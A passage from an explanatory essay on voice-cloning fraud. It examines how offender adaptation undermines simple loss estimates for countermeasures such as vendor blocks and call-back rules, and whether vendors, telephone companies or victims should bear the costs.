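The calculation assumes that changing one stage leaves the percentages at the others unchanged. This will not hold when people adapt. Suppose that half of the usable clones belong to clumsy callers, whom 2 percent of victims believe, and half to skilled callers, whom 18 percent believe. The average is still 10 percent. If the vendor block stops only the clumsy callers, it halves the number of clones but reduces the loss by only 10 percent, to $648,000. If it stops only the skilled callers, the loss falls to $72,000.

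The 70 percent figure for the call-back rule could hide a similar problem. It might mean that every company follows the rule most of the time, or that 70 percent of companies always follow it and the rest never do. In the second case, fraudsters could seek out the companies without the rule, like the thief looking for banks that still accept voices, and the saving would disappear. The rule would still protect the companies that follow it, but it may increase the danger to the others.

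Anyone using such a calculation for a real decision should therefore estimate how offenders will respond before multiplying. The calculation also leaves out every harm that isn't a payment. For example, none of the measures in the table would give an actor back control of their voice, and a call-back rule in an accounts department would not help a school in lockdown.

### Whether the burden falls on the wrong people

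Many people will find it unfair that vendors profit from voice cloning while banks, schools, police forces and older people have to defend themselves against it. A vendor can release a better model in a day, while a public agency may need years to replace its voice login, at taxpayers' expense.

The objection is strongest against measures that depend on potential victims being vigilant. These do little good, and they make it easy to blame someone who believed she was hearing her grandson. The objection is weaker against call-back rules and better logins. Companies and agencies chose to treat a voice as proof of authority or identity, and they would be vulnerable to mimics and dishonest insiders even if there were no speech generator vendors. The false number in New Hampshire likewise exploited a weakness in the telephone system that ElevenLabs did not create.

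The organisation best placed to make a change need not be the one that pays for it. The British rule already separates the two to some extent by shifting most of the loss from victims to firms that could have stopped the payment. But it places no obligation on the vendor whose software made the voice or the telephone company that carried it. A government could require both to contribute to reimbursement or to the cost of replacing voice logins.

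Dividing that bill would be difficult. Investigators often can't tell which generator a fraudster used, and developers of free models may have no income to tax. A levy on all commercial vendors would make careful ones pay for fraud committed with other companies' generators, and would raise prices for patients and narrators. Charging less to vendors whose consent checks pass independent tests would be fairer, and would give the others a reason to improve theirs.
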